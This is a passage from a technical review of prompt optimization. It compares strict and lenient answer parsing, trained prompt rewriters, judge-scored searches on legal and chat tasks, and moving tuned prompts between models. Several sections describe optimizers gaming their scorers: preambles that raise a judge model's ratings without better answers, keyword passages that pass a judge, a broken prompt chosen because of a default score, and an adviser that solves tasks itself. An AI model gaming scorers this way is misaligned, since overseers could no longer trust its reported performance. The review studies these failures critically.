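Whether a format fix counts as an improvement depends on why the format matters. If another program has to read the answers, a correct answer it can't parse is as useless as a wrong one, so a prompt that makes the answers readable improves the system. But if the format matters only to a benchmark's scorer, the gain is mostly better agreement with the scorer. For example, a student could use "C" as easily as "(C)", even if the scorer accepts only one. In both cases the model may know no more than before, so it would be a mistake to report the gain as better reasoning.

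One can separate the two by scoring the same responses twice. A strict parser accepts only the required format, while a lenient one looks for the answer anywhere in the response. Let F(p) be the share of answers with prompt p that are correct but that only the lenient parser accepts. For baseline prompt p₀ and optimized prompt pₛ,

strict gain = lenient gain + [ F(p₀) − F(pₛ) ]

The term in brackets is the part due to format. If the lenient gain is close to zero, the prompt mainly made correct answers readable.

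Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, provide most of the numbers for this calculation. They required JSON answers to math problems and compared a simple hand-written prompt with optimized ones. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 wrapped their JSON in Markdown code fences, so a strict parser rejected every answer.

| Model and problems | Hand-written prompt, strict | Hand-written prompt, lenient | Optimized prompt, strict |
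|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 0% | 32.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 0% | 47.5% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, gains of 87 and 95 points nearly disappear when the lenient parser scores the baseline. On the harder MATH problems, Gemma's optimized prompt is still 8 points ahead of the lenient baseline, so it seems to have improved more than the format, unless the lenient parser missed some correct answers. Qwen's optimized prompt scores below the lenient baseline, but its own lenient score would be higher, because in two of the five runs it produced doubled backslashes that the scorer couldn't read. For this reason, one should rescore both prompts with the lenient parser.

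The problem also affects large, recent models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics problems, reports that light parsing of the answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0 without any change to the prompt. Someone optimizing the prompt against the raw scores could have reported much of that increase as a gain from optimization.

A lenient parser used during the search can hide the opposite problem. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) studied HotpotQA prompts that told the model to output only JSON. The share of responses that put reasoning before the JSON was 2.7% with the initial prompt, but 26% with prompts optimized by TextGrad, 39% with GEPA and 62% with MIPROv2. The scores rose because the scorer tolerated the extra text, but a program that accepts only JSON would reject those responses.

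Rescoring has limits, as the MATH-500 case shows. A lenient parser would recover the six misformatted DeepSeek answers and raise the baseline to 87.6%. If it recovered nothing else, the gain would shrink from 5.6 points to 3.2. It can't recover the 12 answers that the model never gave. Recovering those would require rerunning the baseline prompt with a higher token limit. A parser that is too lenient also creates errors, for example by crediting a correct number that the model mentioned and then rejected.

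Format fixes can also mislead in a transfer grid. A prompt that repairs Qwen3's answers on GSM8K would probably add almost nothing on Gemma or Mistral, which already comply, and it would therefore look specific to Qwen3. The baseline rate of format errors on each receiving model would show whether this is the reason. (A layout may also raise a score because a judge model likes it, and then a lenient parser would not help.)

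### Which edits went with gains

Format fixes are only one kind of edit. Gong and Wen studied 2,095 successive revisions from the prompt-optimization framework DSPy, across five models and 11 benchmarks. For each prompt feature, they compared the change in accuracy after revisions that increased it with the change after revisions that did not. They weighted the revisions to adjust for differences between the prompts before editing, such as length. GPT-4o rated some features, and a program found others by searching the added text for set phrases.

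Across 75 combinations of feature and task type, four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

| What the revision added | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| General instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
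| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic, such as true-or-false expressions | −8.3 points |

These are associations, and Gong and Wen don't claim that the edits caused the changes. Optimizers usually change several things at once, and they may add warnings when a prompt is already doing badly. The arithmetic result comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Average accuracy on the arithmetic tasks was already 97%, so scores could fall much further than they could rise. The result for redundant material is also uncertain, because Gong and Wen use word count as a proxy for redundancy, and on sequential tasks longer prompts were associated with gains of 9.7 points.

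The last two rows seem to conflict with the MATH-500 case, where a prompt that contained many prohibitions and demanded only the answer raised both models' scores. One likely reason is that the MATH-500 models reason in a hidden section before they answer, so they can still reason at length when a rule restricts the visible answer. Several of Gong and Wen's models, including GPT-4o, have no such section, so a request for brevity can cut the reasoning itself. Gong and Wen suggest this explanation for the logic tasks. If it is right, an instruction to output only the answer could help a reasoning model but hurt a model that reasons in its visible response.

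## Trained prompt rewriters and searches scored by a judge model

A program that scores exact answers compares each one with a correct answer, though it can misread the answer's form. Writing tasks and legal analysis often have no single correct answer, so developers have a judge model rate each response. A search for high ratings may find better answers or just answers in a style the judge overrates. Prompt rewriters provide some of the clearest evidence on this, because training one means trying thousands of prompts against the same scorer.

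### How a rewriter learns

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to use a large language model as the rewriter. The rewriter, a copy of Google's PaLM 2-S, revises the baseline prompt. The frozen model, either PaLM 2-S or the larger PaLM 2-L, answers training questions with the new prompt, and the rewriter's reward depends on how well the answers match the correct ones. Training also penalizes the rewriter for drifting from how it wrote before training.

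The training algorithm tries to maximize

average reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the rewriter's probability distribution over prompts, π_ref is the same model's distribution before this training, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximizes this quantity is

π*(p) ∝ π_ref(p) · exp( R(p) / β )

The ideal rewriter multiplies each prompt's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward R(p). If rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and one prompt scores 0.2 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about seven. With a much smaller β, a string of gibberish with a high reward can become more likely than an ordinary sentence.

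Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.9% to 53.6% with PaLM 2-S and from 37.0% to 83.8% with PaLM 2-L. The baseline prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", and the new one was "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." On film-review sentiment, the baseline already scored 96.3%, and the new prompt added 0.3 points. Kong and colleagues report that the rewriter always produced readable prompts, whereas RLPrompt produced unreadable strings, and they credit both the penalty and the use of a capable language model. They tested only PaLM 2 models, and they tested each prompt only on the model it was optimized for.

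### A query refiner on unseen models

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, trained a "query refiner", a small open model (Gemma-2B) that rewrites each user's question separately. They first trained it on pairs of original and improved prompts, then used reinforcement learning with Llama 2 7B as the frozen model. The reward combined a safety score with a quality score from a reward model, a small judge trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model scored each answer against the user's original question, so a rewrite that changed the subject would score badly. The objective also included the drift penalty.

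The team then tested this refiner with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were not used to train it. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The win rate is how often an automatic evaluator prefers the model's answer over one from an earlier version of GPT-4. The last column uses a larger reward model that supplied no rewards during training.

| Answering model | Win rate without → with refiner | Gain, reward model used in training | Gain, unseen reward model |
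|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 7.3% → 8.3% | +0.48 | +0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.6% → 16.2% | +1.33 | +1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% → 55.4% | +0.55 | +0.09 |

The win rate rose more on the two receiving models than on the source model, Llama 2. Llama 2 loses to GPT-4 on more than nine requests in ten, so most improvements in its answers are too small to change the winner. The larger gains on the receiving models therefore don't mean that the refiner suits them better.

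The two reward models use different scales, but the one used in training gave clearly higher scores in all three cases, while the unseen one did so only for GPT-3.5. Its other two gains are well within the margin of error. On a second set of requests, the source model's score rose by 0.28 with the training reward model and fell by 0.44 with the unseen one. At least part of the source model's gain therefore seems specific to the scorer. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings or exact-answer scores for these requests, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have found GPT-4o's answers better.

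### Rewriters rewarded for correct answers

Several later rewriters are trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write prompts for a frozen copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The rewriter reads ten of the frozen model's attempts at a task, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the frozen model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. On held-out puzzles, the trained rewriter's prompts raised accuracy by 16.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 points for its prompts before training. They also did better than prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote from the same marked attempts.

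The researchers set the drift penalty to zero, but the prompt they published from training is still readable. It contains instructions not to guess and to work through every step. The rewriter started as a model that writes ordinary language, and 50 training steps may have been too few for it to drift far.

In the transfer test, the rewriter read ten attempts by each new model and wrote new prompts for it. This tests whether the rewriter's skill transfers, rather than whether a fixed prompt does. Transferring the skill should be easier, because the rewriter can respond to each model's own mistakes. Even so, the gain was large only on gpt-oss-120b, a bigger model from the same family. The average change was slightly positive on GPT-5-nano and slightly negative on three other models.

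One possible reason is that the rewriter had learned to make gpt-oss reason more. The team ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and chose tasks on which a higher setting helps a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a 32,000-token reasoning budget, would gain less from an instruction to work through every step. This can't explain all the failures, since the other receiving models also ran at a low setting.

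Unlike these rewriters, an adviser writes new advice for each question or at some point during a task. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small Qwen models this way. In their tax test, the answering model attempts to calculate a person's tax, the adviser comments on the attempt, and the model revises its answer. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a 4-billion-weight adviser called Caddie for agents that search for evidence over several steps. Caddie's reward depends only on whether the agent eventually succeeds. The table shows average gains, in points, over the same model without the adviser or the rewritten prompt.

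| Task | Gain on source model | Gains on receiving models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (rewriter) | gpt-oss-20b +16.8 | gpt-oss-120b +12.3, GPT-5-nano +1.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 −1.7, GPT-5.4-nano −2.7, Gemma 4 26B −3.4 |
| Tax calculations (adviser) | GPT-4.1 mini +12.0 | GPT-5.2 +18.4 |
| Translation from Kalamang (adviser) | GPT-4o mini +12.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 +4.9, GPT-5 +1.6 |
| Multi-step questions, 20 passages supplied (Caddie) | Qwen3-4B +25.3 | Qwen3-30B +13.2, Kimi K3 +12.4, Qwen3.8-27B +9.3 |
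| Multi-step questions, Wikipedia search (Caddie) | Qwen3-4B +10.8 | Kimi K3 +6.2, Qwen3-30B +0.8, Qwen3.8-27B +0.8 |

The tax test has only 25 cases, so its exact figures are uncertain. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the native gain, because an untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. GPT-5 already translated Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, nearly as well as the human expert in the comparison, which left little room for improvement. In another experiment, Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain from an adviser on competition mathematics. They suggest that the adviser could add no knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked.

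Caddie may have helped the larger agents partly by telling them when to stop. The agents could use at most 8,192 tokens of context in the multi-step tests, and Kimi K3 without advice did worse than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. In a separate analysis of web-search tasks, Polezhaev and colleagues found that the small agent did best when Caddie suggested further searches, while the larger one did best when Caddie told it to answer with the evidence it already had.

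A reward for correct answers doesn't ensure that the frozen model is doing better work. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on a self-contained task such as a math problem, an adviser can learn to solve the problem itself and have the frozen model copy the answer. Accuracy would rise, but the test would be measuring the adviser's ability. The other team's adviser, which had to learn how long each user likes reviews to be, did something similar in one example. For a user who wants ten words, it recommended a very short review and then included a finished one of eleven words.

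### Preambles trained to raise a judge's score

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained a rewriter to produce preambles, which are instructions placed before a user's question. They trained it on a judge model's ratings instead of correct answers. In the main version, both the rewriter and the frozen answering model are Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. The judge is Cohere's much larger Command R+, which writes a short critique of each answer and rates it from 1 to 10.

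For each training question q, the rewriter π samples two preambles, p and p′. The frozen model answers the question once with each, giving answers c and c′, and the judge rates both. The judge reads the question and the answer but never sees the preamble. Training then reduces the loss

( R(q, c) − R(q, c′) − β [ ln( π(p) / π_ref(p) ) − ln( π(p′) / π_ref(p′) ) ] )²

The loss is zero when β times the bracket equals the difference in ratings. It therefore trains the rewriter to raise the probability of the better preamble relative to the worse one by an amount that matches this difference.

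The researchers chose a low β of 0.03 because the preambles only had to influence the answers, not read well to people. If the ratings enter the formula unscaled, a difference of one point requires a difference of 1/0.03, or about 33, in the bracket. Since e³³ is more than 10¹⁴, a penalty this weak leaves the rewriter almost free to write anything that scores well, though in practice early stopping keeps it from going that far.

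The rewriter trained on questions from UltraFeedback, a mixed collection of requests, and was tested on MT-Bench, which has 160 questions in eight areas, including writing, roleplay, coding, math and reasoning. The preambles raised Command R7B's average score from 7.29 to 7.93. Two more rewriters were each trained with a different frozen model. One raised Command R's score from 7.83 to 8.18, and the other raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 8.06 to 8.22.

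Alazraki and colleagues then used each rewriter with the other two answering models. These rewriters see only the question, so a receiving model gets the same kind of preamble as the source model and nothing tailored to it. This makes the results easier to compare with the transfer of a fixed prompt than those of Singhal and colleagues. The table gives the gains over each model's score without a preamble:

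| Rewriter trained with | Gain on Command R7B | Gain on Command R | Gain on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | +0.64 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Command R | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.16 |

Scores rose in all nine cases. On Llama, the rewriters trained with the two Command models worked nearly as well as the one trained with Llama itself. The standard deviation of each score over five runs was 0.05 to 0.10, so the smallest gains are uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain gains in all six transfers.

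The team also tested transfer to other judges. They gave Command R7B's answers to three judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Without preambles | With preambles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | +0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | +0.31 |

The gain under the unseen judges was between half and three quarters of the original. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, the preambles added 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge and 1.2 with GPT-4. These are good results by the usual standards of a transfer test, because the preambles still raised scores after a change of answering model, judge and benchmark.

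### Higher scores without better answers

Alazraki and colleagues made two independent checks. They had expert annotators rate Command R7B's answers for correctness and quality on the same 1-to-10 scale, without knowing which ones were generated with the preambles. They also checked all three answering models' final answers to the math and reasoning questions against the correct ones.

| Measure | Without preambles | With preambles |
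|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Human rating, Command R7B | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| Correct final answers, math and reasoning, all three models | 45.9% | 44.2% |

People saw no difference, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. MT-Bench has only about 40 math and reasoning questions, so that drop is less than one question per model and doesn't show that the preambles made the models worse at math. The human ratings can't rule out a small improvement either. Each condition had 240 labels, and if single ratings typically vary by two or three points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. A true gain of 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the judge's 0.64 probably would not.

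The judge's scores rose most on math and reasoning, which is surprising because the judge has reference answers in those areas and the share of correct answers there had not gone up. The researchers noticed that, with the preambles, the models arranged their reasoning in separate paragraphs under explanatory headings. They suggest that this improved layout alone may explain the higher scores, but they didn't test this. A simple test would be to remove the headings from the same answers and have the judge score them again.

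Other results from the study fit the idea of a general style. The team trained versions of the rewriter that never see the question, so their preambles can't contain help with any particular problem. These rewriters still raised Command R7B's score to 7.76, about three quarters of the full gain, and kept over 80% of the gain for the two larger models. Length alone does not seem to explain the gains. When the team had Command R7B lengthen its answers, its score hardly changed with Command R+ as the judge and fell with the other three judges. The preambles also don't have to make sense to a person. Those from the Command rewriters lay out a plan for the answer, while Llama's repeat phrases and sometimes aren't fluent, but both kinds raise scores.

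A judge that overrates a style will reward it in any model's answers. A simple formula shows how the gain can survive a change of judge as well. Suppose that judge j scores an answer by its quality plus a bonus for style, with weight wⱼ. The gain on answering model t is then

gain(t, j) = Δquality(t) + wⱼ · Δstyle(t)

Suppose also that the preambles don't affect quality, so the first term is zero. The gain will still be positive under every judge with a positive weight, as long as the model can follow the style instructions. Judges may well share a positive weight for headings, since developers train them to predict human preferences. Alazraki and colleagues also cite earlier findings that judge models favor visually appealing answers regardless of content. Averaging the scores of several such judges would not help, because their errors are in the same direction.

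Changing the judge model only tests whether the judges score outputs similarly. To isolate the part of the score that reflects quality, researchers need an independent check that doesn't reward the same style.

A gain in style can be a real improvement if style is what the user wants. Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser to fit worked math solutions to individual students, some of whom like to see several methods or questions addressed to the reader. A judge model decided whether each solution matched the student's preferences, and the average reward reached 0.948 out of 1. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same as without the adviser, which shows that the adviser did no harm. The preambles also changed only the presentation, but flat accuracy is a problem in that experiment because the score was supposed to cover correctness, whereas this reward was meant to measure presentation.

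### Legal questions scored by a lenient and a strict judge

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, studied how prompts from an ordinary search with one judge transfer to another. They used Swiss law exam questions that require written answers. They optimized the prompts with ProTeGi, also known as APO, and each answering model revised its own prompts. One set of searches used ratings and feedback from Qwen3-32B, a fairly lenient judge, and the other used DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. The team then scored every final prompt with both judges on 2,541 test questions. The table shows the gains over the benchmark's own prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100.

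| Answering model | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |
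| Average | +5.73 | +6.66 | +4.22 | +3.07 |

For all four models, prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned to the strict judge gained under the lenient one. The paper calls this asymmetric transfer, but the comparison mixes two scoring scales, and the strict judge's lower baseline scores left more room for gains. Comparing the prompts under the same judge avoids this problem, and it shows that the searches with the lenient judge mostly found prompts that scored better with either judge. Under the lenient judge, prompts tuned to it gained 2.7 points more on average than those tuned to the strict judge. Under the strict judge, the prompts tuned to the lenient judge still gained 2.4 points more, and they gained more on three of the four models.

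Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback was mostly about things the answers should not have included, so the search added prohibitions and narrow rules, such as which articles of the criminal code not to discuss in a defamation case. The lenient judge's feedback was about what was missing, so the search added general outlines for a legal answer. This explanation is plausible, and narrow rules accumulate in a similar way in other prompt searches. But the two judges differ in more than leniency. The lenient one is a Qwen model, as are two of the four answering models, one of which is the judge itself. There was also only one search for each pairing of answering model and judge, so luck may have affected some of the differences.

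The study did not check the judges' scores against human ratings or exact answers, and it left out the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which a program could have scored. The researchers did review the ten questions with the largest gains. They found the baseline answers weak and the new ones more detailed and legally plausible, and they concluded that the prompts had improved the reasoning and not just the format. Those ten questions are a poor sample for testing that conclusion, because the researchers chose them by the judges' scores. The new answers were also all longer, and the prompts tuned to the lenient judge include outlines that prescribe the same kind of sectioned layout that may have raised scores in the preamble experiment.

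Some of the gain is probably still real. The benchmark's prompt has odd restrictions, such as telling the model to say that no information is available if it finds no relevant considerations. In one of the reviewed cases, the old wording limited which law the model could apply, and this kept it from the correct answer. Blind ratings by lawyers on a random sample of answers would show how common such cases are.

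One search, for Qwen3-32B, used the lowest of three judges' scores instead of a single judge's score. The resulting prompt improved that combined score by only 0.79 points. It gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge alone and lost 0.78 with the strict one. Elganayni and colleagues think that conflicting feedback held the search back. The gain may also have been small because exploiting one judge's scoring habits does less to raise the lowest of three scores. In that case, some of the larger gains in single-judge searches came from exploiting such habits. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

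### Matching a judge's keywords

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from several months of running self-improving agents on contract and compliance work. One agent had to find and explain defects in contract clauses, and a judge model compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. An optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of terms the judge weighted heavily. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

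Wahi writes that the agent's precision in finding defects did not change, so there was some independent check, but the paper gives no figure. The claim probably comes from the system's separate score, which compared the agent's decision about each clause with a human reviewer's. This check shows that the agent didn't find defects more accurately, but it doesn't show whether the agent's explanations became better or worse.

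The starting score may have been low partly because the judge wrongly failed good explanations. In another case from the same project, it failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase. If this was common, the fixed passage would have helped some good explanations pass along with bad ones, much as a format fix recovers correct answers that an exact scorer can't parse. Having people grade the explanations before and after the change would show how many of the newly passing ones were good.

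The 23.1% and 80.0% figures are also hard to interpret. The test sets that score explanations separately seem to have fewer than 20 cases each, and no case count below 20 can produce both percentages. Either the two runs scored different numbers of explanations or the figures combine several test sets. Wahi acknowledges that the sets are small, that each figure comes from a single run, and that every model in the system belongs to the same family.

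Wahi reports no test of this prompt on other models. An instruction to use certain words is easy to follow, so the gain would probably carry over to most answering models if the judge stayed the same. It would be less likely to survive a new judge, unless that judge also compared explanations by their wording. The preambles' gain, by contrast, survived a change of judge as well.

The project also produced a case where the search exploited the scoring program rather than the judge's taste. The optimizer was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to human ones. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings in a usable form. The scoring program silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original ratings, the average error fell from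 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken prompt, a mistake that only a human review caught.

Held-out examples would not have revealed the fixed passage or the missing rubric, because the same judge or scoring program would have graded them. On the project's largest test set, a later search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement generalizes. It is reasonable evidence that the prompt had not memorized its training cases, but a prompt tuned to the judge's preferences would have produced the same gains on both sets.

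## Moving a tuned prompt to a new model

Companies often replace the model behind a product with one that is stronger, cheaper or possible to host themselves, and the prompts they tuned for the old model then have to work on the new one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026), which advertises a product for this job, says that optimizing prompts and checking responses takes days to weeks. If a prompt does badly after the move, that usually doesn't show that its original gain was never real.

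### Falling short of the new model's best prompt

A copied prompt can disappoint even if it beats the baseline prompt. Let pₜ be the prompt that a search on the receiving model t would find. The copied prompt pₛ falls short of it by

S(t, pₜ) − S(t, pₛ) = G(t, t) − G(s, t)

which is the gain available on the new model minus the transferred gain. In the programming study by Faisal and colleagues, other models' prompts fell short of a model's own by 2.2 points on average, although copying still helped.

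Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this shortfall "model drifting". In their example from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the best prompt for GPT-5 scores 68.7% on Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama's own best prompt scores 79.5%. But Llama also scores 68.7% with the ordinary starting prompt. Copying GPT-5's prompt missed an 11-point gain, but it left Llama no worse off than before. (The two scores match to two decimals, so the comparison may have used the starting prompt itself.)

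### How PromptBridge adapts a prompt

PromptBridge tries to make up the shortfall without a new search for every task:

1. Collect a set of alignment tasks. Wang and colleagues used 54 programming tasks.
2. For each task, search for a good prompt on the source model and another on the receiving model. The model answers sample questions, and GPT-5 reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The search keeps three separate groups of prompts so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early. It ranks prompts by 0.8 × performance + 0.2 × behavior, where behavior is an automatic check that the code parses, defines the required function and avoids risky commands.
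3. Show GPT-5 the resulting pairs of prompts and have it summarize how the receiving model's prompts differ from the source model's. This written summary is the mapping.
4. For an unseen task, give GPT-5 the source model's prompt and the summary, and have it write a version for the receiving model. This step requires no answers or scores from the new task.

On the alignment tasks, performance measures how closely the text of an answer resembles a reference answer. Two correct programs can look quite different, so some of the prompt pairs may reflect style more than correctness.

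The main test used SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that require an agent to change real software repositories. Optimizing the prompt on o4-mini raised that model's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. Wang and colleagues then moved the prompt to other models:

| Receiving model | Default prompt | Copied from o4-mini | Adapted by PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.0% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

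The paper reports a 27.39% relative improvement over the copied prompt for o3, which appears to be a mistake. By the paper's own formula, the 12.6-point gain is 37.7% of the copied prompt's score. Dividing by the adapted prompt's score instead gives 27.39%.

On Terminal-Bench, which has 80 command-line tasks, the prompt came from GPT-4o and the reported improvement for o3 is 39.44%, also relative. In a related experiment, o3 scored 36.25% with the default prompt, and Wang and colleagues report that the copied prompt did no better. If they applied their formula correctly here, o3 gained at most about 14 percentage points, or 11 tasks.

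On SWE-bench, the copied prompt beat the default by 1.4 points on o3 and 1.0 on Llama, though these differences of seven and five tasks could be chance. The adapted prompt gained far more on o3 than the original search had gained on o4-mini, so adapting the prompt did more than restore the original improvement.

### Is it translation or just a better prompt?

GPT-5 may simply have written a better prompt. As a control, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the prompt knowing only the name of the receiving model. The table shows average accuracy on five programming benchmarks:

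| Receiving model | Starting prompt | GPT-5 rewrite, no mapping | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.0% |

(The paper labels the starting prompt "direct transfer" from GPT-4o but also describes it as a default prompt, so this table doesn't show a tuned prompt failing.)

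The mapping seems to help on four of the six models. On o3, most of its advantage over the plain rewrite comes from one benchmark, CodeContests, where the rewrite did unusually badly. Another experiment varied which model summarized the differences and which wrote the final prompt for Llama 3.1 70B. In this case, the writer's skill mattered much more than the mapping. When GPT-5 wrote the prompt, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 50% to 52%, whichever of four models wrote the summary. GPT-5's rewrite without a mapping averaged 51% on the same two. When Qwen3-32B did both jobs, accuracy fell to 37%, below the starting prompt's 45%.

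The published prompt for o3 is further evidence of this. It begins "You are the o3 model" and then lists requirements such as using the exact function name, returning only Python code, handling empty inputs and avoiding slow algorithms. Apart from the opening, almost all of this is reasonable advice for any model. Running the o3 prompt on GPT-4o would test this. If GPT-4o improved as much as o3, PromptBridge would have improved the prompt in general rather than translated it.

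Adapting a prompt to the new model can also lower performance. Wang and colleagues moved only the planning agent of a four-agent programming system from GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 70B. The system solved 92.1% of HumanEval problems with the copied prompt and 87.2% with the adapted one.

### Which parts of a prompt break

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) split the prompt before moving it. Their task at Amazon is to extract attributes such as color or screen size from product listings and return them as JSON. They keep the attribute definitions and labeling rules word for word. A program searches for new versions of the parts that follow a provider's conventions and of the output instructions, such as the JSON schema and what to write when information is missing.

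Their list of differences between models that can break a copied prompt includes:

- the chat template, which separates instructions, user text and answers
- the context limit, from 128,000 to a million tokens in their examples
- how reliably the model keeps to a required output structure
- how strongly it responds to the system message
- whether it accepts images
- its default level of randomness and its tendency to write out its reasoning

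The program rejects any candidate that produces invalid JSON or violates a policy. Among the rest, it maximizes F1 − λ · risk. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) with recall (the share of correct values that the model finds). The risk term penalizes rule violations and answers that vary between samples.

| Model | F1, copied prompt | F1, adapted, text only | F1, adapted, with images |
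|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | 77.25 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | 77.73 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | 79.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | 79.08 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92 | 77.49 | 78.04 |

Adapting the text added about 0.5 to 1.5 points. The larger gains in the last column also depend on the pictures, which give the model new information. On the two Claude models, the adapted text prompt roughly tripled the cost per product and added little more than half a point. The clearest benefit was that adapted prompts took two days of human work instead of 60 and did about as well as prompts that experts had written for each model.

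Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the statement of the task transfers reliably, while structure and interface need adapting. The small gap between copied and adapted prompts is compatible with this, but the search never changed the statement of the task, so we can't tell whether rewriting it would have helped. The paper also doesn't report how often the copied prompts produced invalid JSON, so it is unclear how much of the gain from adapting them came from format compliance.

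Even so, the split is useful, and the model providers' own guides supply examples for the parts that depend on the model:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Likely effect on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the task | What counts as a product's color | Still true, but less useful if the model already knows them |
| Requirements of other software | Return only JSON with these fields | Still necessary, perhaps with different wording |
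| Corrections of a model's habits | "Be concise" | Useless or harmful if the habit has changed |
| Interface conventions | Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | May stop working altogether |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider the instruction "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that capitalized orders to use a tool, written for models that used tools too rarely, can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. Since Claude 4.6, a request that supplies the beginning of the final answer returns an error. With GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's interfaces places its top-level instructions after the user's input, so the same text can reach the model in a different order. The guides give no measurements for most of this advice, and the error does not show that supplying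 the beginning of an answer never helped an older model.

### Searching on a cheap model for a stronger one

Some developers might prefer to tune a prompt on one model and deploy it on another. GEPA's transfer from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini suggested that this could work. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on four tasks and eleven models in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. In their version of GEPA, a cheap model answers the questions during the search and a strong model revises the prompt. Answering takes more than 96% of the tokens, so using the cheap model for it saves most of the cost.

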